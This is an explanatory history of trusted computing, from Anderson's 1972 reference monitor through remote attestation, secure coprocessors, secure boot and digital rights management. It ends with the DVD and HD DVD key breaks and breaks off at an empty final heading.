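# Trusted Computing: Governing Data and Code on Computers Others Control

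## Enforcing rules on a computer someone else controls

Trusted computing is a set of methods for enforcing rules on a computer that someone else runs, and for checking over a network that the enforcement is in place. The owner of some data or code sets the rules. The operator runs the computer and may want to break the rules. The ideas go back to work for the United States Air Force in the early 1970s. Their main commercial form today is confidential computing, in which a processor keeps a customer's data hidden from the cloud company that hosts it.

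Suppose a hospital wants a company to analyse patient records on the company's own server. The hospital is the owner and the company is the operator. The hospital sets four terms: only a program it has approved may read the records, the company may use them for one study only, the program may answer at most 1,000 queries, and the company must delete the records by a set date. A contract can state these terms, but the hospital also wants them enforced on the server itself, and it wants a way to check whether they are.

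### What encryption leaves open

The hospital can encrypt the records so that only someone with the key can read them. This protects data at rest on a disk and data in transit on a network, and both protections are now common. It leaves data in use unprotected. The Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group, calls data in use "the new frontier" in *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2023). *Hardware-Enabled Security* (Bartock, Souppaya and Knoll, 2026), a draft report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes the same gap in traditional cloud services.

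The gap arises because an ordinary program cannot search a record until the server has decrypted it. The server therefore needs the key, and it holds the decrypted records in its memory. The company's administrators control the operating system and, on a cloud server, also the hypervisor, the software underneath that runs several virtual machines on one computer. Control of either lets them read the memory. Without breaking the encryption, they can then open the records with a different program, use them for a second study, reset the query counter or keep a copy past the deletion date.

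### Access control and usage control

Access control governs who may read which data, and under what circumstances, while usage control governs what happens to the data afterwards. Etalle, Pretschner and colleagues, in their summary of a research seminar on usage control, give the example "delete after thirty days". The hospital's rule about the approved program is access control applied to a program instead of a person. The hospital's limits on purpose, number of queries and storage time are usage control.

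Park and Sandhu's *The UCONABC Usage Control Model* (2004) sets out what usage rules require of a system. A classic access check happens once, before use begins. Park and Sandhu add checks during use and records that change as a result of use. Each query would lower the company's remaining allowance, just as buying an e-book lowers the buyer's balance. In their model, the person the data describe, here the patient, also holds certain rights over the data. The model covers how to decide whether to allow use and mostly leaves enforcement aside. Park and Sandhu write that controlling data that have already left the owner's server requires a trusted computing base and a reference monitor on the receiving machine, but they do not design either one.

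*Distributed Usage Control* (Pretschner, Hilty and Basin, 2006) sorts usage rules by whether the data's owner can prevent or detect violations. A rule is controllable if some mechanism can prevent the recipient from breaking it. It is observable if the owner can at least detect a violation and respond with a penalty or a lawsuit. The paper compares this to a traffic-light camera, which cannot stop a driver from running a red light but lets the police send a fine. If a rule is neither controllable nor observable, the owner can only ask the recipient to promise to follow it.

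Deletion is hard to place in this scheme because an outsider cannot easily see that data are gone, though a reliable log can show that the delete command ran. Pretschner and colleagues therefore replace the original rule with a weaker one, that the command must run, on the condition that breaking the weaker rule always means breaking the original. Here it does, because the records remain if the command never ran. But running the command does not guarantee deletion, since a backup survives it. The hospital would catch a careless company that never ran the command but miss a dishonest one that ran it and kept a backup. Pretschner and colleagues expected the first uses in fairly controlled settings such as banks and mobile networks, partly because some participants there would break rules by accident. Sixteen years later, the survey *Usage Control Specification, Enforcement, and Robustness*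 (2022) repeats the caveat about deletion in nearly the same words.

### The reference monitor

The reference monitor comes from *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), written for the US Air Force. The Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and its main worry was that a malicious user with a legitimate account would write a program to take over the operating system. A reference monitor checks every attempt by a program to access data, a device or another program against a list of what the program's user is allowed to do. The list works like a table, with a row for each user or program, a column for each file or device, and permissions such as "read" or "write" in the cells.

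Anderson set three requirements for any mechanism that implements the idea:

- It must be tamper-proof.
- The system must invoke it on every access.
- It must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

The size limit is there because testing can show little about a large system. The panel knew of no team that had tried to break into a system of the day and failed. Anderson pointed out that even a failed attempt would not have shown that the system was secure, since the team might have missed a flaw.

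Anderson then checked GCOS III, the operating system of a Honeywell mainframe, against the requirements. The hardware acted as a simple reference monitor by confining each user's program to its own region of memory. But for input and output, programs had to call the operating system, most of which ran with the memory check switched off. The operating system as a whole did not meet the requirements for a monitor because, with its supporting software, it had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to verify. It was also not tamper-proof, since test teams had broken into it several times.

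The trusted computing base (TCB) is all the hardware and software that must work correctly for a security claim to hold. In GCOS III, the TCB included practically the whole operating system. A reference monitor is a way to make the TCB smaller.

All of this assumes that the attacker sits at a terminal and the defender owns the machine. Anderson acknowledged that the reference monitor depends on adequate physical security, protected communications and working hardware. When the monitor guards the hospital's records on the company's server, those assumptions no longer hold, and the monitor fails all three of its requirements.

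The monitor is no longer tamper-proof. As Anderson explained in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2* (1972), nobody can certify a system whose monitor can be altered, whether by a program or by hand. The company can do both, since it can install a modified monitor, start the server from another disk or replace hardware parts.

The monitor also can't check accesses that don't pass through it. The company can read the disk in a different machine, or have the hypervisor, which runs beneath the monitor, copy the memory. GCOS III skipped the check while it was doing work for a user, but an operator can bypass it at any time.

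A small monitor is still easier to verify, but even if the hospital proved it correct line by line, the company could then run a different version. The TCB has also grown to include everything the company's administrators can change, and in effect the administrators themselves.

Enforcing rules on a computer someone else controls requires a part of the machine that resists tampering by the operator, and a way for that part to report what the machine is running.

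### Evidence from a distance

Such a report relies on cryptography. A hash function turns an input of any length into a short, fixed-length string called a hash. Changing a single character of the input produces a completely different hash, and with a good function nobody can feasibly find two inputs with the same hash. A program's hash can therefore identify it like a fingerprint. In trusted computing, a measurement is a hash of code or configuration that a machine records so that others can detect changes.

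A digital signature shows who produced a message and that nobody has altered it since. The signer creates it with a private key and publishes a matching public key, which anyone can use to check it. The checker also needs to know whose public key it is. A certificate is a signed statement that a given key belongs to a given device or organisation. Certificates form chains, in which a manufacturer's main key signs the certificate of an intermediate key, which signs the certificate of the key inside one chip. Someone who already holds the manufacturer's main public key can check every link down to that chip.

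Security chips combine these tools. They can store hashes of the software a machine loads as it starts (measured boot) and lock a key to one recorded state (sealing). An enclave, a region of the processor that hardware isolates from the operating system, gives similar protection to a single program. In remote attestation, a machine sends a remote party signed evidence of what it is running.

*Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, 2023) provides the standard vocabulary for remote attestation. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops the internet's main protocols, published it as RFC 9334. It defines roles and messages but not protocols. The attester is the machine that produces the evidence, the verifier judges it, and the relying party acts on the judgment. An endorser, usually the manufacturer, vouches to the verifier for the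 attester's ability to measure and sign. A reference value provider gives the verifier reference values, which are the measurements to expect from an approved system.

For the hospital, the exchange could run like this:

1. The hospital reviews the study program and gives its hash to the verifier as a reference value. The chip's manufacturer supplies the certificates.
2. The verifier sends the company's server a nonce, a random number that nobody can predict.
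3. A protected part of the server measures the program and signs the measurement together with the nonce.
4. The verifier checks the signature along the certificate chain, checks that the nonce is the one it sent, compares the measurement with the reference value and signs a result.
5. The hospital's key server, as the relying party, applies the hospital's own policy to the result and either sends the decryption key or refuses.

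The protected part in step 3 has to be separate from the program it measures. Otherwise a modified program could report the hash of the approved one. The nonce stops the company from recording good evidence on Monday, changing the program on Tuesday and sending the recording on Wednesday. Birkholz and colleagues concede that even fresh evidence can always be slightly out of date, because the state of a machine can change just after it has signed.

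The messages can take two routes. In the passport model, the server obtains a result from the verifier and shows it to any relying party that asks. In the background-check model, the server sends its evidence to the relying party, which passes it to the verifier. The hospital could also run the verifier itself and depend on one fewer party, but it would then have to keep up with every new version of the chip's firmware and the system software. A 2026 draft on supplying reference values and endorsements, in the IETF's *Remote ATtestation ProcedureS (rats) Internet Drafts*, is based on the premise that not every relying party can do this work, so a verifier typically does it.

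All this gives the hospital better grounds for trust, but it still has to trust someone. Birkholz and colleagues treat trust as a choice one party makes about another system, and trustworthiness as a quality of that system that can inform the choice. Bartock and colleagues call an element trusted if another element relies on it for something critical, and trustworthy if it deserves that reliance. A hospital that sends its records to an ordinary server trusts the company's administrators, whether or not they deserve it. With attestation, it relies instead on the chip's manufacturer, the verifier and whoever reviewed the program. The "trusted" parts of a trusted computing base are also the ones relied on, whether or not they deserve it. Their failure would break the rules, so it is better to have fewer of them.

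### Four questions for any system

Systems designed to provide this kind of enforcement differ in what they measure, who vouches for the measurement, what rule they enforce and which attackers they protect against. The levels of adoption in the Confidential Computing Consortium's *3 Degrees of Confidential Computing* (2026) show how much these differences matter. The levels apply to confidential virtual machines, whose memory the hardware protects from the host.

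The system often measures only the virtual machine's starting image. Many machines in a data centre can start from the same image, so its hash does not identify the program that later reads the records. An administrator who can log in to the running machine can also change it without changing the measurement. To enforce the hospital's rule about the approved program, the system has to measure that program and the machine has to block logins. Even then, the measurement mostly describes the machine at launch, so attestation will not detect an intruder who exploits a bug an hour later.

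The manufacturer vouches for the chip, the hospital or the software's developer vouches for the reference value, and the verifier vouches for the comparison between the measurement and that value. RFC 9334 allows one organisation to hold several of these roles. If the company that operates the server also runs the verifier, the hospital is again largely relying on the company's word.

A confidential virtual machine without attestation protects memory, but nothing prevents the records from being sent to a server that lacks this protection. With attestation, the system typically releases the key only to a program with an approved hash. That rule does not limit the records to one study, cap the queries at 1,000 or enforce the deletion date. Those limits hold only if the approved program itself rejects other uses, counts the queries and erases the records, and if the company cannot restore an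 old copy of the counter. The hospital's review of the program therefore matters as much as the hash.

The Confidential Computing Consortium says that confidential virtual machines protect against the host's privileged software, its administrators and other customers on the same hardware. The customer is still responsible for flaws in the software inside the protected machine. The protection does not cover all physical attacks, and it depends on the physical security of the data centre. Birkholz and colleagues warn that possession of a device makes a number of attacks possible, so a verifier may want to accept only particular devices in places it considers secure. The hospital's records are in the company's building, so the hospital has to decide whether it trusts the company not to attack the hardware physically, or ask for a server in somebody else's building.

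## Protected machines and authenticated networks, 1972 to 1997

Anderson's reference monitor depended on physical security, which guarded computer centres provided in the 1970s. Tygar and Yee, computer scientists at Carnegie Mellon University, later described how users sat at terminals while the mainframe stood behind locked doors, with the security boundary between the terminals and the mainframe.

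Workstations and personal computers removed the physical boundary that had protected earlier machines. They stood in offices and public rooms, with at best a front-panel lock that was easy to pick. Anyone with a few minutes alone could copy the disk, replace system programs or add hardware that logged keystrokes. *Remote Booting in a Hostile World* (Lomas and Christianson, 1995) describes how students at the University of Cambridge took apart computers that served as public terminals in spring 1989 and installed firmware that recorded passwords. The laboratory then altered its anti-theft devices so that a careful user would notice if someone had opened a machine.

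Encrypting network traffic did not solve the problem, because the keys were stored on the same exposed machines. A server that received a request from a workstation needed to know who had sent it and what software had handled it on the way.

### The "speaks for" logic

On a single computer, the operating system records which user started each process, so the reference monitor can look up the source of a request. On a network, a request may pass through a workstation, its operating system and an application, and the server may not trust them all equally. Lampson, Abadi and colleagues developed a theory for authenticating such requests in *Authentication in Distributed Systems* (1992) and built a system based on it at Digital Equipment Corporation.

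The theory deals with principals, the possible sources of statements. People, machines, programs, groups and channels are all principals. A computer receives statements only through channels, such as the wire from a keyboard or a cryptographic key. The notation "K says s" means that someone has signed the statement s with the private half of key K.

The central relation is "speaks for", written A ⇒ B. If A ⇒ B, then whenever A says s, the server may act as if B had said s. A key can speak for the person who holds it, and a member can speak for a group. New relations come from the handoff rule:

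If A says (B ⇒ A), then B ⇒ A.

Any principal can let another speak for it, and anyone who speaks for a principal can make this handoff on its behalf. Certificates work this way. A server trusts a certification authority to speak for everyone it registers. If the authority signs "Kbwl ⇒ bwl", the server concludes that the key Kbwl belongs to the user bwl.

Principals can also be combined:

- "A as R" is A acting in a role R, which limits A's authority. The role can be a job, such as manager, or a program that a machine is running. A ⇒ (A as R) always holds.
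- "B for A" is B acting on A's behalf. A has to delegate and B has to accept, so that B does not add its own authority to A's request by accident.
- "A quoting B" is A reporting that B made a statement. A may be mistaken or lying.

### From a network message to a person

In the example that Lampson and colleagues use, the user bwl logs in to a workstation called WS, which runs an operating system called Taos. An accounting program on WS asks a file server for the file foo. The file's access list has one relevant entry: "SRC-node as Accounting for bwl" may read. SRC-node is a group of approved machines in approved configurations. The server reasons back from the message as follows:

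1. **The channel.** The request arrives encrypted under a key C that the two machines share, with a label pr for the process that sent it. The server records "C quoting pr says: read foo". When the machines set up C, each encrypted a random number with the other's public key, so only the holder of the private half of the workstation's current key, Knode, could have computed C. The server accepts C ⇒ Knode.
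2. **The machine and its operating system.** WS has a permanent key, Kws. When WS started, its boot code signed a certificate: Kws says (Knode ⇒ Kws as Taos). Kws speaks for itself in any role, so it may make this handoff, and the server concludes Knode ⇒ Kws as Taos.
3. **The person.** When bwl logged in, bwl's key Kbwl signed a delegation to Knode and a temporary login key jointly. The login key then signed a short-lived statement that Knode speaks for it. Together these let Knode, when quoting Kbwl, speak for "Knode for Kbwl". By step 2, it also speaks for "(Kws as Taos) for Kbwl".
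4. **The program.** Taos, using Knode and quoting Kbwl, states that the channel "C quoting pr" speaks for "((Kws as Taos) as Accounting) for Kbwl". Step 3 gives Taos the authority to hand this off, since Accounting is only a narrower role.
5. **The names.** Certificates from the authority establish Kws ⇒ WS, Kbwl ⇒ bwl and (WS as Taos) ⇒ SRC-node. After substitution, "C quoting pr" speaks for "(SRC-node as Accounting) for bwl", which matches the access list. The server sends the file.

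The booted software enters the chain at step 2. The boot code can read the private half of Kws when the machine resets. It checks the operating system's hash against the approved hashes, creates Knode, gives its private half to the operating system and signs the certificate that names the operating system. The hardware then has to hide the private half of Kws until the next reset, since otherwise one operating system could sign as another. If bwl had started a different approved system, the certificate would have named that system, and the substitution in step 5 would have failed. In step 4 the server relies on Taos to name the program correctly.

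The login key limits the damage if someone breaks into the workstation after bwl leaves. The workstation erases the key at logout, so nothing can renew bwl's delegation, which expires within about 30 minutes. Fifty researchers at Digital used the system by default. Checking a new certificate took 15 milliseconds on their processors, and renewing a certificate with a 30-minute lifetime used less than 0.001% of a processor's time. The server can also store the whole proof in its audit log to record why it granted access.

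Lampson and colleagues assume that each machine's hardware and local operating system are trustworthy. If bwl opens the workstation and reads Kws from its memory, every step of the derivation is still valid, but the conclusion may be false.

### Dyad and the secure coprocessor

Tygar and Yee wanted to make that assumption true for at least a small part of each machine. Their Dyad project put a secure coprocessor in every host: a module with its own processor, read-only memory and permanent memory inside a physical shield. The module can be accessed only through its normal input and output, and it erases its secrets if someone tries to break the shield.

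IBM had built such modules. Its engineers wrapped a circuit board in many loose layers of fine wire and dipped it in epoxy, so that an attacker could not predict where the wires ran. Drilling breaks a wire, which triggers the erasure of the memory. The epoxy resists solvents better than the wire does, so a solvent destroys a wire first. Temperature sensors trigger the erasure before an attacker can freeze the memory to preserve its contents. An additive in the epoxy absorbs ultraviolet laser light, and the heat cracks a wire. Tygar and Yee thought that a very large company or a government might be able to break the shield, and compared it to encryption, which an attacker with enough resources can also break.

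*Using Secure Coprocessors* (Yee, 1994) describes a system that shielded a small module rather than the whole computer. The shielding was limited in this way because heat restricted a sealed module to one or two circuit boards, nobody could repair it, and its technology would lag the host computer's by perhaps a generation. The system ran Mach, a small operating system kernel, on IBM's Citadel board, which had an Intel 80386 processor and fast encryption hardware.

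Tygar and Yee proposed five uses:

- **Checking the host.** The coprocessor takes control first at start-up and compares the boot program, the operating system and the system utilities with hashes in its own memory.
- **Audit logs.** It computes a cryptographic checksum over each part of a log before the host writes it to disk, so that an intruder cannot alter the log unnoticed.
- **Copy protection.** A software vendor encrypts a program so that only one customer's coprocessor can decrypt and run it.
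- **Electronic cash.** Two coprocessors transfer money directly, without contacting a bank.
- **Electronic contracts.** Two parties agree on terms and their coprocessors carry them out.

Yee and Tygar (1995), in *Secure Coprocessors in Electronic Commerce Applications*, added postage meters.

In copy protection, the vendor is the owner and the customer is the operator. The customer sends the vendor a certificate, signed by a key management centre, showing that a public key belongs to a genuine coprocessor. The vendor then encrypts the program, or its key, for that coprocessor. If the program is too big for the coprocessor, it can swap encrypted pages out to the host's disk, or the vendor can split it between the coprocessor and the host. Yee and Tygar examined the text editor GNU Emacs and concluded that most of its Lisp interpreter could move into the coprocessor while the display code stayed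 on the host.

Electronic cash depends on memory that the operator cannot reset. On an ordinary PC, a user could save the machine's state, spend the money and then restore the saved state. Keeping the balance inside the coprocessor prevents this attack, and a standard database protocol ensures that a transfer either completes on both sides or has no effect. The same kind of memory could hold the hospital's count of 1,000 queries.

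The design protects only what happens inside the coprocessor, so the operator can still read any data that the host processor works on. The start-up check is weaker still, because an attacker can pass it by simulating a normal host well enough. Tygar and Yee could only assume that such a simulation would cost too much. Someone could also swap the coprocessor for a fake, so they suggested that a user's smart card could test it, or that network services could refuse to work with a machine that had no genuine one.

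### Booting over a hostile network

Lomas and Christianson started from a workstation that could not keep lasting secrets. They assumed only tamper-evident hardware, a small program in memory that nobody could change, a reset button and a user who could remember a password. The workstation loaded its operating system over a network that an attacker might control.

The user needs to check the downloaded code against something trustworthy, but people can't easily remember a long hash or a public key. A password is easier to remember, and the code could be stored with a checksum computed from the code and the password. However, an attacker could download the code and checksum, try likely passwords on another computer until one produces the same checksum, and then attach a valid checksum to altered code.

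Their answer is a hash function that many passwords satisfy. Let h be an ordinary hash function, k the password and x the data. The checksum is

q(k, x) = h( (h(k | x) mod 2^m) | x ),

where | joins two strings. The reduction to m bits discards most of the information about the password. If the password has 2m bits of randomness, a complete search leaves about 2^m candidates that all fit the genuine data. Only one of them is sure to produce the checksum that the user expects for altered data. A generated 12-letter password has about 28 bits, so m can be 14, and the attacker has about one chance in 16,000. A wrong guess alerts the user.

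To start the machine, the user presses reset and types the password. The fixed program checks a public key and signature-checking code, erases the password and runs the checked code. This code verifies a signed certificate containing the kernel's name, hash and date, then asks the user whether to continue. The user must change the password after any detected attack and whenever the protected key or code changes. An attacker can still stop the machine from starting by corrupting the download.

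The protocol convinces the person at the keyboard. A server elsewhere learns nothing about which kernel the workstation loaded.

### AEGIS, layer by layer

In *A Secure and Reliable Bootstrap Architecture* (1997), Arbaugh, Farber and Smith designed a boot process for ordinary IBM-compatible PCs. They objected that most computers would have to be redesigned before Yee's coprocessor could take control first, and noted that nobody had built a prototype of that boot process. Their design, AEGIS, changed the BIOS, the firmware that starts a PC, and added an inexpensive memory card. Each boot stage checks a signed hash of the next stage before running it.

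| Level | Contents | What checks it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A small part of the BIOS and the added card, with the checking code, keys, signatures and recovery code | Only a checksum that catches memory faults |
| 1 | The rest of the BIOS and its settings | Level 0 |
| 2 | Firmware on expansion cards, such as video cards | Level 1 |
| 3 | The boot block, which loads the operating system | Level 1 |
| 4 | The operating system kernel | Level 3 |
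| 5 | User programs | Left to the operating system |

In an ideal chain, with Iᵢ for the integrity of level i and Vᵢ for the check that level i performs, I₀ is true by assumption and

Iᵢ₊₁ = Iᵢ ∧ Vᵢ(Lᵢ₊₁).

A level is sound only if the level below it is sound and its check succeeds. The PC departs from this pattern because expansion cards return control to the BIOS when they finish, so level 1 checks both the cards and the boot block.

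Many designs halt the computer when a check fails. Arbaugh and colleagues thought this unacceptable for machines such as network switches, because an attacker could then disable one by corrupting a single file. AEGIS repairs the damage and restarts without help from the user. It replaces a bad piece of the BIOS with a copy from the added card. For anything later in the boot sequence, it starts a small recovery kernel that fetches a verified copy from a trusted server.

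Arbaugh and colleagues calculated that the checks would add 0.1665 seconds to start-up, including 0.114 for the kernel. The figures came from published benchmarks for a 90 MHz Pentium because the prototype was unfinished. The follow-up paper, *Automated Recovery in a Secure Bootstrap Process* (Arbaugh, Keromytis and colleagues, 1998), describes the design of the network recovery. The PC and the server exchange certificates and nonces, prove their identities to each other and agree on a shared key. The cryptography for this first exchange took 754 milliseconds on a 200 MHz Pentium, again a sum of separately timed operations.

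AEGIS assumes that the adversary cannot or will not replace the motherboard or the BIOS. This assumption suits a company protecting its PCs against viruses and careless staff, but not an owner who distrusts the operator. A signature shows only that someone approved a component, and Arbaugh and colleagues warned that signing a buggy component could cause a breach.

### Refusing code and recording it

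AEGIS uses secure boot, in which a machine refuses to run code that lacks an approved signature. In measured boot, the machine records the code's hash and then runs it, so that someone else can judge the result. Lampson and colleagues had described both options for ordinary programs. A computer can refuse to load a program that is not on a trusted list, or it can load the program under the identity "unknown" and leave the file servers to deny it access.

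The second option gives the decision to whoever holds the data. If the analysis company from the hospital example uses secure boot, its server enforces whatever keys the company has installed, and the hospital cannot tell what software started or whether the company removed the checks. A record of the boot would not stop a bad program from running, but it would let the hospital withhold the decryption key if one had run, provided the company could not forge the record. The Trusted Platform Module later produced such records.

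The boot code in the 1992 design creates a key that identifies the running system to others. In AEGIS, Arbaugh and colleagues left this to the operating system, arguing that building it into the boot process would restrict the operating system's choices.

### The gap in 1997

Protected hardware was on sale by 1997. In 1995, Yee and Tygar listed announced products from Cylink, IBM, National Semiconductor and others. IBM announced its 4758 coprocessor in summer 1997. According to *Secure Coprocessors Research*, a page on Yee's website, it embodied many of the Dyad ideas. But these were specialist devices, and an ordinary PC had no protected place to keep a key. Dyer, Perez and colleagues call IBM's family "high-end" in *Application Support Architecture for a High-Performance, Programmable Secure Coprocessor*.

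There was also no general way for a machine to report its state to a party with no prior connection to it. The Digital system worked because an administrator had registered each workstation's key with an authority that the servers already trusted. When a publisher sold a file to an unknown customer in 1997, there was no agreed format for the customer's PC to list the software it had started, and the PC usually had no key that the customer could not copy.

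## Usage rules attached to digital content, 1994 to 2006

Publishers wanted to sell to customers who controlled their own computers. In the mid-1990s, several groups in the United States proposed attaching usage rules to each work and letting it move only between machines that would apply them. Sibert, Bernstein and Van Wie (1995) pointed out in *The DigiBox* that secure connections such as SSL, then new, protect a file between two points but leave it exposed at each end after delivery. Billing systems had a similar gap, since a meter on a CD-ROM could charge for reading the disc but not for using a copy of its contents.

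In 1990, Ryoichi Mori and a colleague in Japan described a solution for software, called superdistribution. Anyone could freely pass on an encrypted program, because a protected module in each user's computer held the decryption key and a record of what that user was entitled to run. The American designs extended this to text, music and film. Every machine that receives a file then has to act as a reference monitor for it, even though the customer owns and operates the machine and may be a stranger to the publisher.

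### The DigiBox container

Sibert and colleagues worked at Electronic Publishing Resources, a Californian company later renamed InterTrust. Their DigiBox is a file or data stream that holds content ("properties") and controls, which set the price, the permitted operations and what the customer's machine must report. Controls can be sent with the content or separately, and cryptography ties them to it.

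In one example, a container holds two properties, P1 and P2, but a control set only for P1. A customer with just this container can use P1 on the stated terms but cannot use P2. A second container has no content, but has a control set for P2 and a cheaper one for P1. A customer with both containers can use P2 and choose between the two offers for P1. A seller can therefore change a price or grant a new right without sending the content again.

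The publisher encrypts the container's header with a transport key, TK, which the customer's machine computes from two parts:

TK = K_box ⊕ K_local

The symbol ⊕ means exclusive or, which combines two strings of bits so that neither string alone reveals the result. K_box is unique to the container and travels inside it, encrypted with a public key. K_local sits in protected storage on every machine that can process the container. Other keys, stored in the encrypted parts of the container, unlock the content. A publisher can use many of these keys so that the loss of one exposes little of the content. For a film, Sibert and colleagues propose encrypting all of the sound, with four keys per block, but only some of the video, because encrypting even 10 percent of a compressed video stream makes it useless to a copyist.

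Anyone who can watch the machine do this work can read the keys, so Sibert and colleagues preferred to run it in a secure processing unit, a single tamper-resistant package containing a processor, memory, programs and keys. Few computers had one in 1995. They thought that software alone, if moderately hard to defeat, would be enough for many sales between businesses, where fraud was less likely and easier to tolerate. They weighed the cost of security against losses from fraud.

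### The Virtual Distribution Environment

The company's patents applied the idea to a whole network. *Systems and methods for secure transaction management and electronic rights protection* (Ginter, Shear and colleagues, 2012), a European patent that goes back to a February 1995 filing, describes a Virtual Distribution Environment. Authors, distributors, payment clearinghouses and readers each have a node, normally with a secure processing unit. The nodes establish each other's identity and agree on keys before exchanging anything. Together they form what Ginter and colleagues call a "virtual black box", spread across the premises of people who need not trust one another.

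The work passes along a "chain of handling and control", in which each party can add terms. Suppose an author charges $1 per use. A distributor puts the work into a collection, adds a $5 charge for the collection and requires a report on the use of each item. The reader's node merges the two sets of terms and decrypts the work only when all the resulting conditions are met. It then records the use and sends the payments and usage reports back through a clearinghouse.

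The scheme also protects usage reports with their own rules, so a reader's terms can limit what a publisher learns. Ginter and colleagues list medical records among the data the system could protect, for the patients' sake. They wanted one standard for selling content, securing data and electronic banking. The claimed security depends on every node in the chain, and the patent allows software to replace the protected hardware at some or all of them.

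### Stefik's repositories and rights language

Mark Stefik developed a similar design at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto. *System for controlling the distribution and use of digital works* (Stefik and Casey, 1997), a patent filed in November 1994, describes devices called repositories. A repository has storage, a processor and a clock with its own battery. It holds works together with their usage rights and exchanges them only with other repositories. A music player or printer contains its own repository, so a work stays under control until someone hears or prints it.

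Stefik and Casey require three forms of integrity in a repository. Physical integrity means its case resists or detects tampering. Communications integrity means it deals only with devices that can prove their certification. Behavioural integrity means it installs only software that an authorised organisation has tested and signed. Repositories come in security levels, so a publisher can demand more protection for a new film than for a cheap text. At level 0, security depends mostly on the user's honesty. At level 3, an attacker needs special tools to open the repository, and nobody can reset its clock without authorisation. A level 5 repository erases its identifiers if tampering goes past a set threshold.

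Xerox's *The Digital Property Rights Language* (1998) defines the rules that repositories enforce. Its rights cover moving works (copy, transfer, loan), showing them (play, print), reusing them (extract, edit, embed), and managing files and software. A copy adds one usable copy to the world. A transfer does not, because the sender's repository deletes its own. The software carries out only the rights on a work's list. A publisher might attach this list to an electronic book, here in simplified notation:

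```
Play
Copy    to: security level 3 or higher
        fee: $5 per copy, to account 678
Loan    copies out at once: 1
        rights removed from the loaned copy: Copy, Loan
Delete
```

The owner of the book can read it for free, copy it for $5 to a sufficiently secure device, lend it to one person at a time, and delete it. Nobody can print it, because the usage rules don't list printing.

A work made of several parts can carry conflicting rules. Stefik and Casey give the example of a magazine with four articles, of which two allow printing, one allows it for a fee and one forbids it. Under a strict rule, a request to print the whole magazine fails. Under a lenient rule, the reader can print everything except the forbidden article after paying the fee.

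### A copy and a loan between repositories

In a copy, a customer, Larry, buys the book from a distributor. The exchange combines the patent's steps with the challenge that Stefik, in *Shifting the Possible*, describes:

1. Larry's repository sends its certificate, signed by a "master repository" that vouches for devices. The certificate contains a public key, a security level and an expiry date.
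2. The distributor's repository checks the signature and looks Larry's device up on a "hotlist" of compromised repositories. If either check fails, the session ends.
3. The distributor's repository encrypts a nonce with Larry's public key. Only the holder of the matching private key can decrypt it and send it back, so a certificate copied off the network is useless.
4. The distributor's repository proves itself to Larry's in the same way. The two then exchange session keys and synchronise their clocks.
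5. Larry's repository requests a copy. The distributor's repository confirms that the Copy right is on the list and checks its conditions: security level, required licences, number of copies, fee and time limits.
6. It attaches the rights that the new copy will carry and sends the work. Both sides report the charge for billing, so that neither can hide it.

Larry then lends the book to his friend Bob for a week. Their repositories go through the same checks. Larry's device sends an encrypted copy without the Copy and Loan rights, and marks its own copy as lent, so Larry can't read it. At the end of the week, Bob's device deactivates the loaned copy and Larry's reactivates the original. The devices don't need to communicate for this because each has a clock. If Bob could turn his clock back, both could read the book.

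Backups could have defeated Stefik's scheme, because a user could back up a book, transfer it to someone else and then restore the backup, again and again. Yee's electronic cash faced the same attack, which he countered with memory that the user could not reset. Stefik made restoring a backup a right with its own conditions. The backup is an encrypted file that nobody can use until a repository restores it, and the publisher might allow three restorations before requiring the repository to request permission.

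The certificate and the nonce prove that the other device holds a key the master repository once certified, but not what software the device is currently running. In the design of Lampson and colleagues, by contrast, a fresh certificate named the operating system that had started. A repository's software is trustworthy only if the device has never installed anything uncertified and nobody has extracted the device's key. An impostor with a stolen key would pass every check until the key appeared on the hotlist.

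### Fair use

Copyright law lets people use parts of a work without permission in some circumstances, such as quoting a book in a review. American law calls this fair use. Whether a use is fair depends partly on its purpose, but a repository receives only a request to copy or print. The rights language relies on facts that a device can establish from certificates, its clock and its own settings. Xerox gives "play for educational purposes" as an example of a right the language cannot express. A publisher could only approximate it, by letting anyone with a valid student or teacher certificate play the work.

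Stefik acknowledged that his systems would give publishers more power. The systems would block a user whose purpose was fair but not covered by the rights attached to the work. Without a copy to use, that user could not even argue fair use in court. Stefik's answer was partly that automatic billing would make very small fees practical, so many disputes over fair use could become negotiations about cost. He also expected publishers to compete over the rights they offered. One newspaper might forbid printing while another allowed it for articles more than a week old.

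For the remaining cases he proposed a Digital Property Trust, run by publishers, equipment makers, librarians, consumers and others. Librarians, researchers and teachers who showed that they understood fair use could get special licences with discounts, free use and fewer restrictions. Insurance would cover losses if a licence holder published a work without authorisation, and watermarks would help trace the source.

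Stefik's proposed licences would help people whose status someone can certify in advance. A reviewer with no licence would still be blocked, and a certificate would not stop a teacher from using a copy for something else. Uses that the law allows without permission would also come to depend on a licensing body. No organisation had the authority to act as the trust when Stefik wrote, and he accepted that publishers might behave as a cartel in some markets. Copyright expiry was another problem, because the date depends on when the author died and on national laws that can change during the life of the work. The dispute over who should decide such matters grew when the computer industry planned protected hardware for ordinary PCs.

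### The DVD and its successor

When Stefik wrote, several companies had trusted systems in early testing, none of them compatible with the others. The film industry's DVD put a simpler design into millions of homes. Studios encrypted their discs with the Content Scrambling System (CSS), and player manufacturers received keys under a licence that also required them to restrict copying.

In October 1999 a group that included the Norwegian teenager Jon Lech Johansen released DeCSS, a program that decrypted DVDs on an ordinary PC. The group had obtained a key from a licensed software player that hid it poorly. CSS, the DVD encryption scheme, also used keys of only 40 bits, and cryptanalysts soon showed how to recover a disc's key without a player key. *The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution*, a 2002 paper by four Microsoft employees, describes how the code spread through websites,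 newsgroups and T-shirts, although American law made it a crime to develop such tools.

The Advanced Access Content System (AACS), for HD DVD and Blu-ray discs, has stronger encryption and a way to recover from a break. Every player holds a set of device keys, and every disc carries a block of data from which approved players can compute the disc's key. If a player's keys leak, the licensing body can change the block on future discs so that the leaked keys do not work on those discs.

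In December 2006 a programmer using the name muslix64 released a tool for decrypting HD DVDs, and users found the keys it needed in the memory of software players. In early 2007 others published a single key that worked for the discs released up to then. The licensing body revoked the keys of the software players involved, and their users had to install updates to watch new films. Within weeks someone published a key for the new discs too. Revocation could not protect discs already sold, which anyone with the old key could still decrypt.

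### One break supplies everyone

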